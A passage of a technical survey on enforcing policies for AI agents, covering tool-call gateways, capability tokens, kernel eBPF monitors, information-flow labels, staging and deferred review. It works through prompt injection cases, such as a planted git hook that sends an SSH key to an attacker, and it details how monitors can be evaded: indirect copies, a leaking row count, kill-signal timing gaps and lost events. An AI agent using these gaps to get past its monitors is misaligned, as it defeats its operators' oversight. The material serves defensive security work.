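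They tested the design in 3,621 trials with four models and simulated versions of two business services, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure when protected data reached the agent or its answer, or when a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although more of the completed work was both safe and useful. A few agents still worked out protected facts from what they were allowed to read, including one that used the number of rows in a filtered reply.

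The released version would not stop the forty refunds, because its rules for running totals have been designed but not implemented. The tests did not cover such rules either.

### AWS's AgentCore policy

AWS sells a gateway of this kind as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how the gateway intercepts each tool call and checks it against Cedar rules that the customer keeps outside the agent's code. A security team can therefore change a limit without asking developers to release a new version of the agent.

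The gateway connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools to agents and calling them. AgentCore generates the Cedar schema from the tools' MCP descriptions. Each tool becomes an action, and each of its parameters becomes a typed field, so AgentCore can reject a rule that misspells a tool's name or compares a numeric parameter with text.

The schema also limits an ordinary rule to the caller's identity and the current call's parameters, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. AgentCore can therefore enforce the 200-euro limit, but it can't directly compare the card with the shop's order records or add up the day's refunds. The refund tool or another service has to make those checks.

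In June 2026, AWS added content checks to the same policies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) presents them as a defence against prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. They could catch a malicious instruction in a customer's email before the agent acts on it. Unlike a comparison of two numbers, a judgement about text can be wrong, so it is safer to use these checks alongside the refund limit than in place of it.

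### Short-lived tokens and call budgets

A gateway that holds one permanent key must rely on its rules for every call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, propose issuing a separate permission for each action. They call it a capability token. It is a small signed record that allows one agent to use one tool, for a short time and for a fixed number of calls. A grant for the refund agent, adapted from their banking example, might look like this:

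```
grant process_refund {
  action: write
  resource: "payments/refunds"
  intent: [refund_return]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [get_order]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [card_id]
}
```

A refund then goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the refund and declares its purpose, which must be on the grant's `intent` list.
2. The policy engine checks that the agent has a valid token for looking up orders, that its trust score is high enough and that it holds no forbidden combination of permissions.
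3. It also checks where the card number came from. A number that appears only in untrusted text, such as a customer's email, fails.
4. If every check passes, the engine signs a token that expires after 30 seconds and covers one call.
5. The gateway verifies the token, including the remaining number of calls, and forwards the refund.

A stolen token is of little use under this scheme because it works only for one agent in one session and soon expires. But the budget of 1 allows one call per token and doesn't limit the euros refunded. The conditions for issuing a token don't include a count of earlier refunds, so an agent could obtain forty tokens one after another. The published policy language also can't compare an amount with a limit. The shop would still need Cedar or Rego to enforce the 200-euro limit, and a stored total to enforce the 1,000-euro limit.

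The declared purpose is also weak evidence because the model supplies it, and an agent under an attacker's influence can still declare `refund_return`. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge this and use the declaration only to tie a token to a purpose the policy allows. Looking up the approved return is a much stronger check. Checking where a card number came from doesn't establish that the card belongs to this order, since another customer's card would pass if it appeared in a trusted record.

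An agent can pass part of its permission to another agent through a new token. The new token must cover the same tool and resource as its parent, and it can't last longer or allow more calls. Because this rule compares each new token with its parent separately, the gateway also has to count calls across related tokens. Otherwise, an agent with five calls could give five to each of two helpers.

The trust score starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7. With the grant above, one mistaken refusal would lower the score to 0.56, which is too low for another refund. Two more refused attempts would lower it to about 0.27, and under the default settings the engine would then isolate the agent. If the agent did other work instead, it would need 79 successful calls to get back to 0.8. With these settings, a shop could lose its refund agent for an afternoon because of one mistyped card number.

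Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents that use tools. With AgentCap, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 points for GPT-5.4. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the drop for GPT-4o was 11.7 points.

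These are good results for rules that contain no attack patterns. However, the developers wrote each policy by hand, already knowing the benchmark's tools and tasks, and ran each test only once. A shop can't list its customers' requests as completely in advance. Some attacks still succeeded because the policy left an argument or a data field unprotected, and such omissions are probably more common in a policy for a real business.

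### Cedar at the gateway and in the kernel

The refund agent's own machine also needs rules, or the agent could read another program's credentials there and contact the payment service directly. Tigera's *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents* describes using Cedar for the rules at both the gateway and the machine. The gateway evaluates the rules about tools and identities. A translator turns the rules about files and connections into eBPF programs, which run at BPF LSM hooks and at network hooks for the agent's container.

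For the refund agent, a kernel rule in this style could be:

```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"connectNetwork",
  resource
)
unless { resource.host == "gateway.internal" };
```

This rule forces every request through the gateway, where the refund rule applies.

Tigera says that its translator compiles only the part of the Cedar policy that concerns the operating system and leaves the rest at the gateway. The refund limit would therefore stay at the gateway. The connection rule needs another component to find the address of `gateway.internal` and update it when it changes, because the kernel receives a numerical address rather than a name.

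A shared language gives the security team one place to write and review rules, and makes it less likely that the gateway and the kernel will enforce different rules. The rules can still be wrong. If someone adds a file-sharing site to a list of approved destinations that both layers use, both will allow it. Tigera doesn't report how many rules compile or how often the two layers make different decisions.

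### Rules written by a language model

A language model can do much of the slow work of filling in the details missing from hundreds of instructions. Zheng and colleagues gave Codex, running GPT-5.5, each of the 607 policies about events, along with the repository it came from and a guide to ActPlane's rule language. Codex wrote a rule for every policy, and all the rules compiled, although two needed a second attempt. The job took 34 minutes and cost about $17.

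A compiler checks only that a rule is well formed. Two language models cross-checked all the rules and people reviewed 100 of them, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many errors were found. About two-thirds of the clauses notify the agent when they match but don't prevent anything.

In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 translated 38 of the policies into rules, and Zheng and colleagues tested the rules on 190 short sequences of agent actions. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations but wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 harmless sequences, 17 times because a rule was too broad. After the model revised its rules once, using evidence from the missed violations, detection rose to 94.7%. But the researchers tested the revised rules on those same violations, and they don't report whether the revision also caused more false alarms.

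*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) adds more checks before a rule goes into use. Autoformalization means having a model translate ordinary language into a formal language, in this case Cedar. One model writes the rules from the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. Cedar's own tools then reject bad syntax, unknown fields, contradictions and rules with no effect. A second model, the critic, compares the rules with the original text. The first model revises its rules using feedback from both Cedar's tools and the critic.

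Mondl and colleagues tried this on a policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Hong and colleagues had already written checks by hand for 23 of the rules, and in one set of 300 ordinary sessions, those checks kept violations of the 23 rules at zero. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded sessions through their Cedar rules, which covered more of the policy. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of the 300 sessions, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to write to a record.

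Mondl and colleagues treat a higher blocking rate as a sign of better coverage, but they didn't measure whether the agents could still do their work. Their results give reason for doubt, because the rules hardly separated ordinary sessions from hostile ones. Among sessions with an attempted write, the rules blocked 99% of the ordinary ones and all 32 of the hostile ones. The rules that fired most often require the agent to repeat the patient's details and get the user's confirmation before writing. The recorded agents probably had no reason to do this, but a live agent might learn to after being refused. A hospital would need to know whether live agents do so before it switched the rules on.

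One of the published rules also shows how a valid rule can fail to serve its purpose. It is described as forbidding requests for clinical data without a patient identifier, but it searches the request's text for `"patient_id":null`. If the agent leaves the field out, the rule doesn't match. The strict checker still accepts the rule because its syntax is correct and every field it uses exists.

People make such mistakes too. One example in AWS's guide to Cedar is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below 500. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, the guide to a feature that generates Cedar from ordinary sentences, advises customers to avoid phrases like "a reasonable amount" and to verify the result. AgentCore offers several levels of automatic checking. The loosest, according to AWS, accepts any rule that fits the schema. The strictest rejects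 a rule if the analysis finds anything suspicious, but it would not catch a refund limit of 500 written in place of 200.

A solver can get closer to the meaning. In Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, a model drafts the rules, and a program called Z3 then searches for a counterexample to a statement that must always hold. For the shop, the statement could be "no permitted refund exceeds 200 euros", and the search would be for a request that satisfies

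permitted(request) and amount(request) > 200 euros

If Z3 finds a counterexample, the model has to revise the rules. If Z3 proves that none exists, the statement holds for every request the system can describe, which no number of individual tests could establish. Administrators then confirm the rules. The proof is useful only if someone wrote the right statement and the rules receive correct facts at run time. In ActGov, a language model supplies some of those facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If it gets one wrong, a proven rule can still permit a harmful call.

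For a rule about money, it is worth having someone other than the rule's author write a few test requests from the original instruction, with the expected answers:

| Request | Expected answer | Mistake it would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200.00 euros | Permit | "Less than" instead of "at most" |
| 200.01 euros | Deny | Rounding to whole euros |
| −50 euros | Deny | No lower bound |
| 200 pounds | Deny | No check of the currency |
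| 150 euros, with no order data available | Deny | A missing value that lets the refund through |
| 500 euros of store credit through another tool | Deny | A limit on one tool but not on its equivalent |
| Two refunds of 150 euros at once, with 200 left in the budget | Permit one | Both requests reading the same total |

The Cedar rule above fails the test that uses pounds. It compares a number of cents with 20,000 but doesn't check the currency, even though the manager specified euros.

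## Writing rules that depend on earlier actions

A company wants its agent to check the server inventory locally and upload status reports to `api.github.com`, but the inventory must not leave the company. Sistla and colleagues use three commands to show why this is hard to express as a rule:

```
curl --json @report.txt https://api.github.com   # 1
cp servers.csv report.txt                        # 2
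curl --json @report.txt https://api.github.com   # 3
```

The first command uploads a harmless report. The second copies the inventory over the report, and the third uploads the inventory under the report's name. The first and third commands are identical, open the same file and connect to the same server, so any rule applied to one action at a time must allow both or deny both. Such a rule could deny every upload, which stops the reports, or deny all access to the inventory, which stops the checks. To allow the first upload and deny the second upload, the policy engine has to keep a record of the copy.

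### Labels and the join

Tether remembers it by giving each file a label. A sample policy has four confidentiality labels:

Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret

A ⊑ B means that label B is at least as restrictive as label A. When data from two sources mixes, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. With the four labels above, the join is the more restrictive of the two, so Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive.

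A policy can also track whether data comes from a trusted source. Each file then has a pair of labels, and the join works on each half separately:

(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)

A script that combines the inventory with text from a web page produces a file that is both confidential and untrusted. Neither input's label is higher than the other's, so the join can't simply be defined as "the higher label".

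The upload example needs only the confidentiality labels. The inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public, and one rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public. The table shows the labels after each command.

| Command | Inventory | Report | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Sensitive | Public | |
| 1. Upload the report | Sensitive | Public | Allow |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | Sensitive | Allow |
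| 3. Upload the report | Sensitive | Sensitive | Deny |

The rule mentions neither the inventory nor copying. Tether works out what each command copied by tracing its system calls in a trial run, and it updates the labels after every copy it allows. The rule therefore still holds if the agent replaces command 2 with two copies through a temporary file:

| Command | Temporary file | Report | Decision |
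| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2a. Copy the inventory to `tmp.csv` | Sensitive | Public | Allow |
| 2b. Copy `tmp.csv` over the report | Sensitive | Sensitive | Allow |
| 3. Upload the report | Sensitive | Sensitive | Deny |

Ten intermediate copies would make no difference, because the rule checks only the current label. If the agent copies a public template to a new file and uploads the copy, Tether allows the upload.

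An agent can also move data without copying a file. If it prints the inventory with `cat`, the contents become part of the model's input, and the model could retype them into a new file. Tether therefore also keeps a label for the agent's context. Output from a Sensitive file raises the context's label to Sensitive, and any file the agent then writes text to receives that label.

A fuller version of the upload rule checks the join of the file's label and the context's label. After `cat servers.csv`, it denies every upload to `api.github.com`, including the harmless report. The company wanted to allow both the local checks and the reports, but under this rule the agent must either upload the report before it reads the inventory or use a check that prints nothing.

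### ActPlane's labels in the kernel

In ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues keep the labels in the kernel and update them as the agent's processes run. Each label names a source, such as a program or a file, instead of a level of secrecy. The engine assigns each source one bit in a 64-bit number, called a mask, and stores a mask for each process, file and network endpoint in eBPF maps. When data moves, the engine combines two masks with a bitwise OR, which sets every bit that is set in either one. With only two of the 64 bits shown, a leak through a notes file would look like this:

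```
agent's process                     01
.env, a file of passwords           10
agent reads .env                    01 OR 10 = 11
agent writes notes.txt              00 OR 11 = 11
backup program reads notes.txt      00 OR 11 = 11
backup program opens a connection   denied: .env bit is set
```

The OR gives the combined set of sources, so it is the join for this kind of label. The engine applies the OR when a process forks, executes a program, reads, writes or connects, so it can follow data through a script or compiled program that no tool call mentions. ActPlane never removes a bit when it passes labels on, whereas in Tether, copying a public file over the report would make the report Public again.

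**Time conditions.** Some rules concern the order of events, not the movement of data. In ActPlane's language, a rule for a Python project could be:

```
rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "src/**/*.py"
```

The rule stops a commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit to the source code:

| Event | May the agent commit now? |
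| --- | --- |
| The agent edits `src/login.py` | No |
| The tests run and fail | No |
| The tests run and pass | Yes |
| The agent edits `README.md` | Yes |
| The agent edits `src/login.py` again | No |

The engine stores only whether each condition currently holds, so it doesn't have to search a log at every commit. Without the `since` line, one successful test run would permit every later commit.

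The rule is still easy to get wrong. It matches the name of a program, so it would probably ignore a test run started with `python3 -m pytest` and then block a legitimate commit. It would also accept `pytest tests/test_login.py`, which runs only one test file.

**Child domains.** ActPlane groups rules into domains, one for each process tree. A child domain follows its parent's rules as well as its own:

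rules(child) = rules(parent) + local rules

For example, a security team could forbid all agents from reading SSH keys, and the main agent could restrict a sub-agent to writing only in `docs/`. The sub-agent can restrict itself further, but a checker in the kernel rejects any change that removes or weakens an inherited rule. The checker also prevents the sub-agent from creating a label that would satisfy an exception in an inherited rule.

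In a test on 21 programming tasks, Codex used this mechanism to submit 110 changes refining the rules for the sub-agents doing the work. The prototype doesn't yet support such changes for every hook and time condition.

### ActPlane's compliance test and overhead

ActPlane had a detection rate of 77.2% in a comparison with three methods that check tool calls. One asks a language model to judge each call, another matches text patterns, and the third, FIDES, tracks labels on the data that passes between tools.

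Zheng and colleagues drew the 38 rules from 15 repositories, and 18 of the rules depended on earlier events. For each rule, Codex wrote five traces, which are short sequences of realistic agent work. Two followed the rule but came close to breaking it or appeared to break it. The other three broke it, one through a direct tool call, one through a script, and one through a command hidden in a harmless-looking file. Codex had no access to the enforcement systems while it wrote the traces.

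The researchers replayed each trace and let an agent running the model Qwen3.6-27B continue for up to five more steps. The same model then judged whether the system had handled the trace correctly. For a violation, the system had to intervene and make the agent aware of the problem. For a compliant trace, it had to not intervene.

| Method | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant traces left alone, of 76 | Correct overall |
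| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

The tool-level methods detected 34 to 40% of the violations. Their overall scores were barely higher than the 40% a monitor would get by never intervening, which would be correct on all 76 compliant traces. They missed so many violations mainly because two-thirds happened inside a script or another file. On direct violations, all the methods performed about equally well. ActPlane's advantage in practice therefore depends on how often an agent acts through scripts, which programming agents do frequently.

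ActPlane's developers designed the test, and an outcome could count as correct even if the agent didn't finish its task. People checked the judgements that the model had flagged, plus 50 random ones, and agreed with all of them. ActPlane also scored 77.4% when the researchers repeated the test with a DeepSeek model. Part of its score comes from the explanations it sends to the agent, because detecting a violation doesn't by itself make an agent comply.

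ActPlane wrongly intervened in almost one in four of the compliant traces. Codex wrote those traces to be difficult, so the rate should be lower in ordinary work, but the test doesn't show how much lower.

Zheng and colleagues measured the overhead of rules that were loaded but never fired by replaying 68 tool actions and building the Linux kernel. With 32 rules, the replay took 1.9% longer and the build 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%.

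*ContractWarden* reports much higher figures for ActPlane, from tests that mainly read files. ActPlane added 33 to 61% in a virtual machine and 137 to 179% on a physical one, while ContractWarden added 12 to 13% and 36 to 62%, respectively. ContractWarden's developers had an interest in the comparison, but both sets of results for ActPlane are plausible. In ActPlane's own measurements, opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without the monitor and 13.4 with 100 rules. The extra delay hardly matters while a compiler is running or a model is generating a reply, but it could noticeably slow a search through thousands of small files.

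### What ContractWarden, FORGE and Dogwood remember

For each process or file, ContractWarden stores only a 64-bit mask showing which tasks have influenced it and a single bit showing whether it may use the network. Before a task starts, a person marks each listed file as allow, deny or `no_egress`. Marking a file `no_egress` lets the agent use it locally but sets the network bit on any process that opens it. The bit then spreads through files, pipes and local sockets.

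If the company marked the inventory `no_egress`, this would stop the third command. `cp` passes the bit to the report, and the second `curl` gets it from the report.

ContractWarden checks the bit both when a process connects and when it sends data. Otherwise, an agent could open a connection, read the inventory, and then send it. *ContractWarden* reports that the version of ActPlane it tested had no check on sending. ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests, including one for this sequence. Its developers derived the tests from their own design goals, so the result is good evidence that the code does what they intended, but not that the tests cover everything an agent might try.

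A single bit also can't encode exceptions for approved destinations. So if the harness runs under the same restrictions and receives the inventory's contents through a pipe, it would apparently lose its connection to a cloud-hosted model.

**FORGE** remembers the course of the conversation. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe how it builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Its rules are in Datalog, a database query language in which a definition can refer to itself:

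```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
```

These lines mark an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Because the second line refers to its own result, it can follow a chain of dependencies of any length. Another pair of lines does the same for confidential data, and a final rule denies an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted input and confidential data.

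An agent might read a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction, then read a confidential file, and then try to email an outside address. FORGE links the email to both documents and blocks it. It would allow the email if the agent had read only the supplier's document.

A graph also works better than a log when several agents run at once, since an earlier event in the log may not have influenced a later one. FORGE runs inside the agent's software framework, so it can record the command that starts a script but not each file the script opens. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE will enforce a policy, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant link.

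**Dogwood** extends Cedar, the policy language from the refund example. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Dogwood rules can depend on past tool-call requests and their outcomes. A rule can check whether an event occurred within some period, how often it occurred, how many different values it involved, or what those values add up to.

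The shop could use such a total to enforce its limit of 1,000 euros a day. An ordinary Cedar rule in AgentCore can't calculate that total. For now, "a day" would have to mean the last 24 hours, because AWS still lists periods tied to the clock, such as midnight to midnight, as a future feature.

AWS warns that when a rule limits a total, it is easy to count completed transfers by mistake instead of requests. If three $2,000 transfers arrive together and the limit is $5,000, a rule that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero each time and allows all three. A rule that adds up requests would deny the third. Counting requests is safer, but a transfer that later fails might also use up part of the limit.

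AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule that permits a share sale only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares was given within the past hour. As written, the rule doesn't check whether the approval has already been used, so one approval for 100 shares could permit several sales of 100 shares, like the forty valid refunds. Whoever writes the rule would have to add a limit on the number of sales.

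In another example, AWS permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up within the past hour. This might catch a mistyped account number, but it is weak protection against prompt injection, because a misled agent could look up the attacker's account first. An approval that the agent can't create is much stronger evidence.

Checking these rules can take longer as the history grows, and Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on conditions about time. InfoQ reports that AWS's open-source interpreter is for testing only, although AgentCore supports the language. Millstone and colleagues point out that any rule about time or totals needs a trustworthy, ordered history. If an agent could delete an event or change its time, the rule would give the wrong answer.

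Dogwood's history also records little about the contents of files. Sistla and colleagues object that a Dogwood rule can follow data through only a fixed number of copies. They are describing a competitor, but the `tmp.csv` example supports their objection. A rule against uploading any file that the agent copied from the inventory would miss the second copy unless the rule's author added another condition. A rule against all uploads after any use of the inventory would catch both routes, but it would also block harmless reports.

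| System | What it remembers | A rule it suits | A gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | A label for each file and for the agent's context | Upload only public files | Counts and totals |
| ActPlane | The sources behind each process, file and endpoint, and the state of each time condition | Test before committing | Changes inside remote services |
| ContractWarden | The tasks behind each process or file, and whether it may use the network | Keep this file on the machine | Exceptions for approved destinations |
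| FORGE | Links between messages, tool calls and results | Send no outside email based on both untrusted and confidential data | Files opened inside scripts |
| Dogwood | Tool-call requests and outcomes, with their times | Refund at most 1,000 euros in 24 hours | Data that passes through several files |

A team may need two of these. For an agent that edits code and issues refunds, a kernel monitor could track the files while the gateway keeps the refund totals.

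### Over-labelling

An engine that follows data through system calls has to infer which input affected which output. If a program reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, Tether treats `b.txt` as containing data from `a.txt`, even if the program wrote only the date. This is the same problem as dependency explosion in an investigation, but here a false link can block legitimate work.

The common command `grep -r` searches every file in a directory, so it opens any secret files there even if it prints nothing from them. Tether can't determine from the system calls whether the secrets reached the agent, so it treats them as if they had and blocks later actions. ContractWarden has a similar problem with writing, because it may count a file as changed when a process only had permission to write to it.

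FORGE assumes that each model reply depends on every message in the model's input. One confidential document can therefore mark everything the agent does for the rest of the conversation.

Palumbo and colleagues tested how FORGE's rules affect security and task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. They started with agents that had a simple defence, which repeats the user's request during the task. Adding FORGE's rules reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter information-flow policy, agents completed only 33.2%. The more detailed graph therefore let agents complete many more tasks than the stricter policy did, but still about a quarter fewer than they completed without FORGE's rules.

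The usual remedy is declassification, in which a trusted program removes or lowers a label. For the inventory, this could be a script that deletes server names and addresses and leaves only the number of machines. ActPlane's language has a statement for it:

```
declassify INVENTORY by exec "count-servers"
```

The agent must not be able to edit that program, or it could make the program copy the whole inventory and clear the label. Even without editing the program, an agent that controls its input may be able to get more data out of it than the author expected. None of the 607 rules that Codex wrote for ActPlane used declassification, so the study doesn't show how well it works. Tether doesn't include declassification yet, and ContractWarden deliberately gives the task no way to clear its own labels.

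Zheng and colleagues suggest another remedy: starting a fresh subprocess without the inherited labels. This seems to conflict with their design, in which a child process inherits its parent's labels. If every new process started without labels, an agent could read a password, pass it to a child as an argument and have the child send it. The remedy is safe only if something outside the agent's control starts the new process and gives it no labelled data.

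Teams can avoid much of the problem by labelling only a few important files and keeping them out of directories that agents search. Starting a new session and a new container after sensitive work also helps, provided the agent can't carry its notes across.

### What a monitor of one run can't enforce

Even with better labels, monitors could not enforce some rules. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor watches a single run of a program and stops it before a violation, it can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. A run breaks such a rule at a definite point, and nothing later can repair the violation. Sistla and colleagues cite this as a limit on Tether, and it also applies to the other monitors described here.

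"Never upload Sensitive data" and "Never commit untested code" are both safety properties, even though checking the second requires a memory of earlier events.

"The agent must eventually delete the temporary password" is a liveness property, which means it requires something to happen eventually. A monitor can never establish that a running agent has broken this rule, because the agent might still delete the password. The policy's author can often write a related safety rule, such as "start no new task until the password is gone". Adding a deadline also makes the failure detectable, but denying actions can't force the agent to delete the password. AWS plans to extend Dogwood with rules about what must eventually happen, and it will face the same limit if it enforces them only by refusing tool calls.

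Rules that depend on earlier actions also cannot express noninterference, which requires that changing a secret never changes what an outsider can observe, because checking it means comparing several possible runs. For instance, an agent might read a salary file and then upload one public report if the salary is above 100,000 euros and a different one if it is below. Each report is harmless and correctly labelled, but an outsider who knows the pattern can tell from the choice of report whether the salary is above or below 100,000 euros.

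A monitor can prevent this leak by denying all uploads after the agent has read the file, as Tether's fuller rule does. But this also blocks many harmless uploads, and it covers only the channels listed in the rule. A rule can easily leave out a channel like the row count that revealed a protected fact in tests by Millstone and colleagues.

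## Stopping an action: denial, termination, staging and approval

When an agent's action breaks a rule, the team can respond in several ways, and a more severe response isn't always faster. Killing a process is more severe than refusing one of its operations, but the operation has often finished by the time the process dies.

| Response, weakest first | Where it happens | What has already happened when it acts |
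| --- | --- | --- |
| Record | Any sensor | The action is complete, and an analyst may not read the record for hours |
| Warn | A message through the harness | The action is usually complete, and the agent learns of the problem afterwards |
| Ask a person | Harness or gateway | This action hasn't started, but the agent's earlier steps are complete |
| Deny before the operation | LSM hook, harness or gateway | This operation hasn't started, but the same script may have finished others |
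| Kill the process | Kernel | The operation that triggered the kill has often finished |
| Revoke credentials | The service that issued them | Every earlier use has taken effect, and open sessions may continue |

A denial can leave work half done. If a script deletes an old configuration file and the kernel then blocks it from writing the new one, the service has no configuration.

Killing a process doesn't necessarily stop the agent. If the monitor kills `curl`, the harness reports a failed command and the model can generate another. Zheng and colleagues recommend blocking the write when an agent writes to the wrong directory by mistake, and killing the process when a compromised agent writes outside its sandbox. In the second case, it makes sense to end the whole session.

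Revoking a credential can also stop a job that the agent started on another machine, if the job needs that credential. But some services don't check whether the issuer has revoked a token, so they accept it until it expires. Revocation also stops every other program that uses the same credential, so each agent should have its own.

### One deletion and one network send

Suppose an agent runs `rm backup.sql` and the policy forbids the deletion. A team could enforce the rule with a denial at an LSM hook or with a kill signal from a program on a tracepoint:

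```
Denial at an LSM hook
  1. rm asks the kernel to delete backup.sql
  2. the eBPF program returns "operation not permitted"
  3. rm prints the error, and backup.sql is still there

Kill after a tracepoint event
  1. rm asks the kernel to delete backup.sql
  2. the eBPF program sends a kill signal to rm
  3. the kernel deletes backup.sql
  4. rm dies before it can run another instruction
```

The file disappears in the second case because the kernel can't abandon a process in the middle of a system call. The process may hold locks that other programs need, so the kernel marks the signal as pending and acts on it just before returning to user space. Haesbaert tested this in *Signaling from within* on four file systems, under Linux 6.5 and 6.1. The signal always killed the process, but deleting, renaming and truncating files still worked on all four. Ordinary writes failed on three of them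 because those file systems check for a pending kill before writing. Btrfs doesn't check, so the data reached the file.

Killing the process works better when the forbidden operation is starting a program. The kill signal should take effect before the new program runs its first instruction, which is how ActPlane's test-first rule can stop a commit by killing `git`.

If the agent tries to upload the backup, a denial at the hook for new connections prevents the upload from starting. If the connection is already open, the team also needs a check on sending. Haesbaert didn't test killing a process during a network send, but a write to a pipe between two programs went through on both kernels despite the kill. A send also hands its data to the kernel, which can transmit it after the process has died. It's safest to assume that if a process is killed during a send, the data in that call will still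 leave the machine and the kill will stop only later sends.

Tetragon's *Enforcement* gives the same warning about writes and describes a remedy. Tetragon can override the return value of a system call or a security check, so the function never runs and the program receives an error. A policy that must prevent the operation should combine this override with the kill. The file-access example in Tetragon's *Policy Enforcement* does both.

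A simple coding mistake can also make a denial go wrong. eBPF Docs warns that an LSM program's return values have the opposite meaning when the program is attached to a cgroup, a group of processes such as a container. Returning 0 then denies an operation instead of allowing it. A team that moves a rule from a whole machine to one container should test an action the rule allows as well as one it forbids.

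Sophos' *Automated response* warns that automatic termination can affect how the host works and recommends dry runs before production use.

### Staging a command in Tether

Staging avoids half-finished work by running a command without making its changes permanent. Tether, which researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities published in November 2026, stages each shell command an agent proposes.

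Suppose the agent runs a script that copies the confidential server inventory over `report.txt` and uploads the result:

1. Tether places a copy-on-write layer over the host's directories. The script can read the real files, but its changes go to a separate scratch directory.
2. A tracing program records the system calls of the script and its child processes.
3. The script copies the inventory. Only the scratch version of `report.txt` changes.
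4. The script tries to upload the report. A local proxy holds the request and records its destination and contents.
5. Tether infers from the trace that the script copied the inventory and is now uploading it. The file's label forbids the upload, so the proxy drops the request.
6. Tether discards the scratch directory, and `report.txt` on the host still holds the harmless report.

If the policy had allowed every action, the proxy would have forwarded the request and Tether would have committed the file changes to the host without the script having to run again.

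Tether infers effects from the order of reads and writes, so if a process reads several files before writing one, Tether treats the output as a combination of them. For network requests, Tether checks both the IP address and the domain name, so a false name can't hide the real destination.

The proxy must decide on a request while the command is still running, because the command may need the reply. If the policy allows an upload and refuses a later file change in the same script, Tether can discard the file changes but can't recall the upload. The prototype decrypts HTTPS only for the simulated services in its tests. To inspect real encrypted requests, it would need either a proxy that decrypts them or eBPF probes on the encryption library.

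**Limits of strace.** Tether's design would suit an eBPF tracer, but the prototype uses `strace`, an older tool that pauses a process at its system calls. Sistla and colleagues report that this slowed their experiments, though they don't say by how much. The delay is probably worst for builds and searches that make many calls. Tracing also ends when the foreground command exits. Tether pauses any background processes still running, but it can't trace them if it later resumes them. A policy can forbid background processes entirely.

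Sistla and colleagues suggest eBPF as a faster replacement that could also follow background processes. Switching to eBPF would introduce a new problem because an eBPF sensor can lose events when its buffer is full. If Tether missed the event for the copy in step 3, it would treat the report as harmless and allow the upload. An eBPF version would therefore need to discard the command's changes whenever the tracer lost an event.

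### Kairos and decisions that can wait

Tether makes its decision by the end of each command, but sometimes the evidence arrives later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows a setup guide from the web and installs a git hook that runs before every commit. Many projects have such hooks, so refusing the file would often block legitimate work. When the agent later makes a commit, the hook runs and tries to send the developer's private SSH key to an attacker.

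The Kairos system can release an action, refuse it or defer the decision. It runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent accesses the project directory through a copy-on-write layer, and its network traffic goes through a proxy that decrypts it. In the example, Kairos defers its decision on the hook file and lets the agent continue. When the hook tries to send the key, Kairos refuses the request under its policy and then discards the hook as well.

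The policy first refuses any action that an explicit rule forbids. It then releases an action if the values that direct it, such as an address or a command, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It defers everything else to a reviewer, either a person or a language model. The reviewer receives the user's task, the agent's actions and the origin of each value. It can release only deferred actions, so a prompt injection that fools it can't override an explicit refusal.

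How Kairos waits depends on the action:

- **File changes** stay in the copy-on-write layer until the decision.
- **Requests that change something** stay at the proxy, and the agent receives a stand-in reply so that it can continue.
- **Requests that fetch something** can't wait, because the agent needs the real reply. If the policy doesn't release one, the second decision-maker must rule on it before it leaves.

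The Kairos prototype can keep only one group of pending changes at a time. If another action needs to wait, Kairos has to settle the first group early, possibly before the decisive evidence appears.

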